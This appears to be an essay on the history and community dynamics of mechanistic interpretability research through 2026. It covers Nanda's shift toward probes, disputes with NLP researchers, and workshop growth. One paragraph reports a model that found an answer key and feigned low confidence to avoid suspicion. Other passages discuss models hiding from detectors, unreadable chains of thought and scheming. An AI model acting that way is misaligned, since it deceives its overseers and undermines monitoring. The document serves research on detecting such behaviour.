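In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". Robert Wiblin, who introduced the interview, said Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was "probably dead". By 2026 much of the field had moved closer to his view. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers had given up hope that a single technique would solve everything, and the subject was becoming exciting again.

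The guide also describes a success of the kind Amodei had hoped for. Mythos Preview accidentally came across an answer key during a task. A tool that translates activations into English indicated that the model would give the right answer but state low confidence in it, because high confidence would look suspicious, and the model then did so. This is close to catching a model in a deceitful thought, and nobody had planted the behaviour. But such tools sometimes invent details, so their account of a model's reasons can be wrong even when it matches what the model does next.

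Other results from 2026 went against Amodei's timetable, under which interpretability would reliably detect most problems by 2027. The auditing agent in the *AuditBench* experiments was far from that level when it used interpretability tools, though a skilled team might do better.

Nanda also faced doubts about his 2025 view that monitoring the chain of thought was an easier gain than interpretability. The control researcher who commented on his post expected future models to reason in forms that people can't read, and the forum editor who recommended the post also doubted that such monitoring would last. OpenAI's difficulty in monitoring GPT-6 Astra this way gives their doubts some support. Nanda had argued that a model must write down intermediate steps when a task is at the limit of its ability. That may still be true, but as models improve, fewer of the tasks that worry people will be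 at that limit.

### A dividing line that crosses the old one

The new dispute between ambitious and pragmatic researchers doesn't follow the older division between theory and experiment. ARC, a theory-first organisation, and Gao, an experimenter, both want complete explanations of tiny networks. Gao also names singular learning theory and computational mechanics as promising routes. Google DeepMind holds work on toy models to a higher standard because those models are so unlike the most advanced ones. Yudkowsky belongs to neither side, since he doesn't expect either kind of interpretability to produce a safe superintelligence.

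People's views on timing and on the value of partial knowledge predict which side they take better than their training does. DeepMind's team wants results within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. The team thanks Rohin Shah for having been right about many of its points long before the team was. In his 2022 argument with Wentworth about search, Shah already preferred plans that benefit from weak tools to plans that need very good ones.

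Theorists argued that a model under pressure from a detector may learn to hide, while experimenters reported what their tools had missed. The two groups exchanged arguments and results, often before publication. Nanda gave Segerie feedback on a critique of Nanda's own list, and Nanda and Gao each either commented on work that argued for the other's side or thanked people who had argued for it. Both groups now share the worry that models may hide from detectors, but people use it to argue for opposite plans.

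They mean different things by "reliable". Amodei's company means detecting most problems, Nanda means something like 99.9% protection against catastrophe, and Yudkowsky thinks no detection rate would be enough without a way to build a safe model. The meaning of "interpretability" has also broadened. DeepMind's team now applies the term to any work that either uses a model's internals or tries to explain its behaviour, which includes reading a chain of thought.

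Nanda changed his mind more clearly than anyone else in the eight cases. He stated his old belief, gave it up and explained why, although he had done more than almost anyone to popularise the field. His team also says it no longer thinks that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous. It attributes the change mostly to its disappointing experiments, the surprising success of simple methods, and critics such as Shlegeris and Shah, who had long urged a practical approach. Yudkowsky's argument that detecting a problem doesn't provide a way to fix it plays little part in the team's account.

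## A new community beside academic language research

Much of the dispute over deceptive models took place on alignment forums that many academics who study language models did not follow. These academics work in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and by 2016 they were publishing analyses of what goes on inside language networks. When Olah's colleagues turned from images to text in 2021, NLP researchers already had a popular workshop, a set of methods and some scepticism about those methods, learned from experience. Newcomers to the field then announced results that looked familiar to them.

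### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe tried to answer what makes some interpretability work mechanistic, a question that even experienced researchers kept asking. They found four meanings in use. In the narrow technical sense, the work has to identify causal mechanisms inside a network that help turn its input into its output. In the broad technical sense, it can be any description of a network's weights or activations. The narrow cultural sense covers whatever members of the mechanistic interpretability community produce, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

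The table applies the four meanings to three imaginary projects about singular and plural subjects.

| Project | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An NLP professor patches activations to find the attention head that carries the plural signal | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A recruit from the alignment forums trains a linear probe for plurals | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
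| The same recruit reads a model's chain of thought to see why it wrote "is" | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The professor's project best fits the original meaning of "mechanistic", but it is the only one that fails the narrow cultural test. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote in 2024 that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

Some researchers want a stricter technical definition than any of these, under which an explanation must follow the whole causal path from input to output. Even the standard account of induction heads would fail this definition, because it explains how a pair of heads finds what followed an earlier "A", but not how the model recognises that the text is repeating or how it turns what the heads found into a prediction.

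### What NLP researchers already had

Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the split largely to a historical accident. Around 2020, machine learning research centered on computer vision. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) cited the main vision conference as cited any NLP conference. Olah's word "mechanistic" therefore marked a real difference from most vision researchers, who used saliency maps. NLP researchers had borrowed saliency maps only occasionally. They mostly used probes, attention patterns, the geometry of activations and experiments on single neurons, and the newcomers brought much the same methods.

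Some of these methods have a history going back to the early 2010s, when researchers found that they could do arithmetic on the lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a result near "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe see the influence of this work in steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. The maze team's cheese vector is of the same kind.

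NLP researchers had already found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so a high score proved little. They responded by adding baselines and using simpler probes. Jenner and colleagues later took similar precautions when probing the chess network Leela, and Kantamneni and colleagues learned a similar lesson about SAEs.

The older field was also thriving. Its workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at natural language processing (NLP) conferences. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, gave interpretability its own track.

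### The charge of reinvention

The newcomers often came from outside NLP, and sometimes from outside machine learning. Many had heard that language models might threaten human survival and thought understanding the models could reduce the danger. Some alignment researchers argued against publishing any interpretability results, for fear of speeding up AI development. Until mid-2023 the newcomers shared most of their work on forums, in Discord and Slack groups and at invitation-only workshops, where NLP researchers couldn't easily find it. The newcomers may have taken the NLP researchers' absence from the forums for lack of interest.

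When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media. Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, objected that one paper on reading and controlling a model's representations ignored about five years of work on the subject. Hendrycks, later a prominent critic of mechanistic interpretability, co-wrote that paper, so the complaint didn't apply only to people who called their work mechanistic interpretability.

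Activation patching is the clearest example of how the label could mislead. In his 2022 guide to the field, Nanda credited the technique to a paper on ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a language model. He classed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but did not class ROME that way, even though ROME relies on the technique. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that two other groups, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Nanda gave no strict technical definition that could settle which work belonged. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and taste in research.

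Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence for reinvention is mostly social media posts. The posts show that people were annoyed, but not how often newcomers repeated old work or how much time they lost doing so. Saphra and Wiegreffe also come from the older field, though they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda. They don't claim that all the newcomers' work was old. Earlier researchers had described individual attention heads that behaved predictably, but the Anthropic team that discovered induction heads explained how two heads work together, which excited NLP researchers.

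### How people join

Since 2021, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) has been one of the main ways into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. In summer 2024, its scholars spent ten weeks in Berkeley researching interpretability, model evaluations, oversight of AI systems or governance. One of them co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

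Other people teach themselves. By 2025 Nanda was advising beginners who already knew some Python and basic machine learning to spend no more than a month on the essentials. They should learn linear algebra, write a small transformer from scratch, and practise activation patching, linear probes and SAEs, mostly with a set of free coding tutorials called ARENA. They should then spend a few weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each before moving on to research sprints of a week or two. He warned them against reading papers for months before writing any code, a habit he associated with academics.

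A student can do all of these exercises without understanding the 2019 argument for deceptive alignment or knowing what NLP researchers had learned about probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe noticed that popular tutorials often start their literature reviews in 2021 or 2022. A student could therefore learn what superposition is before learning why anyone worried about deceptive models, and might assume that activation patching and SAEs both originated in the field.

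The resemblance is only partial. Recruits need to learn some ordinary machine learning first, and many chose the subject because of arguments about AI risk. At MATS they also work alongside people studying other alignment problems. They may inherit a motive from theory-first research more than a method. Nobody seems to have surveyed recruits about what they learned first, so the claim that the field now has native speakers rests on its teaching materials and on impressions. For example, Sasha Rush, then a professor at Cornell Tech, said in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability was what most excited researchers who had not yet started a PhD.

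### Workshops that doubled twice

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, Nanda announced the field's first academic workshop and called it a "lagging indicator" that the field was gaining academic legitimacy. Two more have followed, including one at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference.

| Workshop | Submissions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024, Vienna | 143 | 93 papers accepted |
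| NeurIPS 2025 | 320 | More than 600 attendees |
| ICML 2026, Seoul | 801 | About 200 posters in the hall, with others online |

The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop of 2024 thus accepted about 65% of its submissions. There seem to be no comparable figures for the other two workshops. The attendance figure comes from *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the 2026 event. ICML (2026) chose only 44 of the 247 workshops proposed for that year's conference.

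Submissions grew 5.6-fold in two years, but the number of serious researchers probably grew less. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions to 24%, and papers whose first author led more than one submission rose from about 6% to 19%. One person was first author of six submissions in 2026. An automated detector also found much more AI-written text than in 2024, particularly in these two groups. The organisers rejected 59 papers before review for incomprehensible abstracts or invented references. Most of the growth still came from papers with at least two authors, which increased 4.7-fold, from about 130 to about 609. Other AI conferences were also growing quickly.

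In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe considered what would happen if alignment researchers lost faith in mechanistic interpretability. They expected some people and funding to leave, and others to carry on out of curiosity. Nanda and his team did lose much of that faith in 2025, yet submissions more than doubled between the 2025 and 2026 workshops. People evidently had reasons to join that did not depend on the strongest safety case, though these include wanting a publication for their CV.

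Saphra and Wiegreffe report that effective altruism charities had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability research. Such grants could make the label attractive to academics who need funding, but a list of grants doesn't show how many people changed their research to win one.

### What citation counts can and can't show

The closest thing to a citation study covers the older field. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a network of 185,384 papers from every paper at two leading NLP conferences between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers that these cited or that cited them. Interpretability and analysis papers at the two conferences grew from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper. Most citations to interpretability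 papers came from researchers working on other topics. The totals are approximate because most papers in the network were sorted by topic with an automatic classifier, which made a fair number of mistakes.

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability. Of those, 60% said interpretability research gave them ideas for their own. Respondents generally agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly without it, but not that progress would have been impossible. Those who knew the subject best gave the lowest ratings of its effect on progress. Even respondents who valued the work complained that its findings were rarely actionable, that its results didn't scale and that it had little effect on the most capable models. A year later, DeepMind's team came to a similar conclusion about its own field, based on experience with different tools.

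Nobody appears to have counted how often NLP researchers and the newer community cite each other, and doing so would be difficult. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, searched for papers using the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and found many that had nothing to do with neural networks. Narrower searches missed relevant papers that didn't use the phrase. Even the review's final search returned mostly medical papers, including one that modelled a type of brain tumour. A citation network built from conference papers would also miss much of what the newer community wrote on forums before mid-2023.

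*Position* (2026), a paper on explainability research, gives another partial count. It used a language model to classify papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and about 19% of those analysed were labelled mechanistic interpretability. That suggests a sizeable presence at general machine learning conferences, but the label covers more than it used to, and the count doesn't separate the two communities.

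### Open problems as a joint statement

In January 2025, Heimersheim, Ortega and colleagues published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with more than 20 authors and funding from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Its authors included Nanda, as well as David Bau and Mor Geva, two academics who study language models. Geiger, whose early use of activation patching Nanda's guide had omitted, was also an author, as were Hoogland and Murfet, who work on singular learning theory. No one from MIRI or ARC, the main theory-first organisations, was an author.

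The authors agreed that the field should try to understand the computations behind a network's abilities in order to achieve concrete scientific and engineering goals. They also agreed that existing methods needed better concepts and better engineering, and that researchers still had to work out how to apply them to particular goals. They cited Saphra and Wiegreffe to define "mechanistic". Those two had described a divided field less than a year earlier, and the authors who now cited them included people from both sides of that divide.

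The review carries a disclaimer that it need not reflect the views of any individual author. Nanda has told beginners not to defer to it too much, because strong-minded people who disagreed with one another wrote separate sections. The review is therefore better evidence that researchers coordinated than that they agreed. As in Galison's trading zones, researchers can agree that a problem is open without agreeing on why it matters or what would solve it.

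### A wider meaning

The workshops' definition of mechanistic interpretability broadened quickly. In 2024 the organisers defined it as reverse-engineering a network's algorithms into mechanisms that people can understand. In August 2025 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited any work that helps researchers use a network's internal states to understand it. Two weeks later, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) advertised an "Expanded Scope" and welcomed any work that improves our ability to understand models. The first definition is close to the narrow technical sense of the term, the second is the broad technical sense, and the third does not require looking inside the model.

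By mid-2026 the meaning of "mech interp" had changed enough that one forum member posted a warning for newcomers reading anything from before 2024. He wrote that the term used to mean reverse-engineering, which people now call "ambitious mech interp". It had come to mean any use of a model's internals to understand, explain or predict its behavior, which people used to call "transparency". An old claim that mechanistic interpretability would detect deceptive alignment is therefore a claim about reverse-engineering, and evidence that a probe can detect some kinds of lie does not confirm it.

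The warning also covered "scheming", a word from theory-first research. In 2023 it meant that a model games its training to protect goals it already has. After experiments at Apollo Research in late 2024, people increasingly used it for a model that uses deception to pursue a goal from its current instructions. Experimenters can produce the second behaviour in a test, but the first is closer to what the 2019 argument described.

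The person who wrote the post thought both changes were reasonable. A commenter who didn't work in the field found it perverse to call a linear probe mechanistic when it reveals no mechanism, and asked whether people really did this. Someone pointed him to the posters from that summer's workshop. Another reader recommended *Mechanistic?* as essential reading for anyone entering the field.

### Whether the communities are merging

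Mechanistic interpretability now shares people, meetings and methods with academic research, which is a reason to doubt that it is a separate community. Saphra sat on the panel at the first ICML workshop on the subject, and the seven organisers included Nanda, Geva and Geiger. In their suggested topics, the organisers credited the groups of Vig and Geiger with early work on activation patching, correcting the attribution in Nanda's guide. A paper co-authored by Michael Hahn won second prize, as Saarland University announced in *Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2024).

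The new community's topics have also reached academic meetings. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* lists 28 full papers at the older workshop in 2025, including a new benchmark for SAEs. The New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *NEMI 2024 Schedule* shows Krueger on a panel about how interpretability could help keep AI safe, between talks by university researchers on how models work. The term "mechanistic interpretability" has returned to computer vision, where Olah coined it. Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues organised the workshop *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* at the main vision conference in 2025.

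Saphra and Wiegreffe say that many academics now use the label "mechanistic interpretability", partly because students want to work on the subject, professors need students, and grants are available. In the terms of Collins, Evans and Gorman, this looks a little like one group's language replacing another's because the first group has more money and recruits. But the pressure is mild, and the academics have kept their methods. In 2024 they were still more likely to use linguistics and the mathematics of formal languages, while the newcomers favoured circuits and followed Anthropic's lead on topics such as SAEs. Many newcomers also kept avoiding NLP conferences in favour of general machine learning ones.

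The organisers of the 2024 workshop wrote that industry and academia had "relatively separate threads of work" with slightly different notation and terminology. Two years later, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno built their programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. That debate divides researchers by their aims, and someone with a background in NLP could take either side. The evidence for a merger with academic researchers is therefore fairly good and improving. The evidence for a merger with theory-first alignment research is much weaker, since that field's best-known organisations were missing from the joint review.

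### What the two interpretability communities exchanged

NLP researchers contributed probes, causal experiments, knowledge of language and experience of the problems caused by missing baselines. Circuits, superposition and SAEs came from the newcomers, along with eager recruits and a concern about deception that most academics didn't share. Each side now uses the other's methods. The newcomers were slow to credit the academic work they used, but have been better about it since 2022. Theory-first researchers mainly contributed the reason many recruits came, and little of what the two groups exchanged was designed to answer the theorists' questions.

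"Mechanistic" has the least settled meaning of the shared terms. Broad definitions have helped people meet, since they let almost anyone submit to a workshop. But two researchers can also agree that mechanistic interpretability is promising while one is thinking of a complete reverse-engineered algorithm and the other is thinking of a good probe.

Few people on either side have said that the other changed their mind about how networks work or how dangerous they might be, and the recorded concessions are about conduct. At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, Nanda conceded that mechanistic interpretability researchers had not engaged with the specialised NLP venues that shared their interests. Some had been put off by ACL's rules on sharing drafts before review, which ACL has since relaxed.
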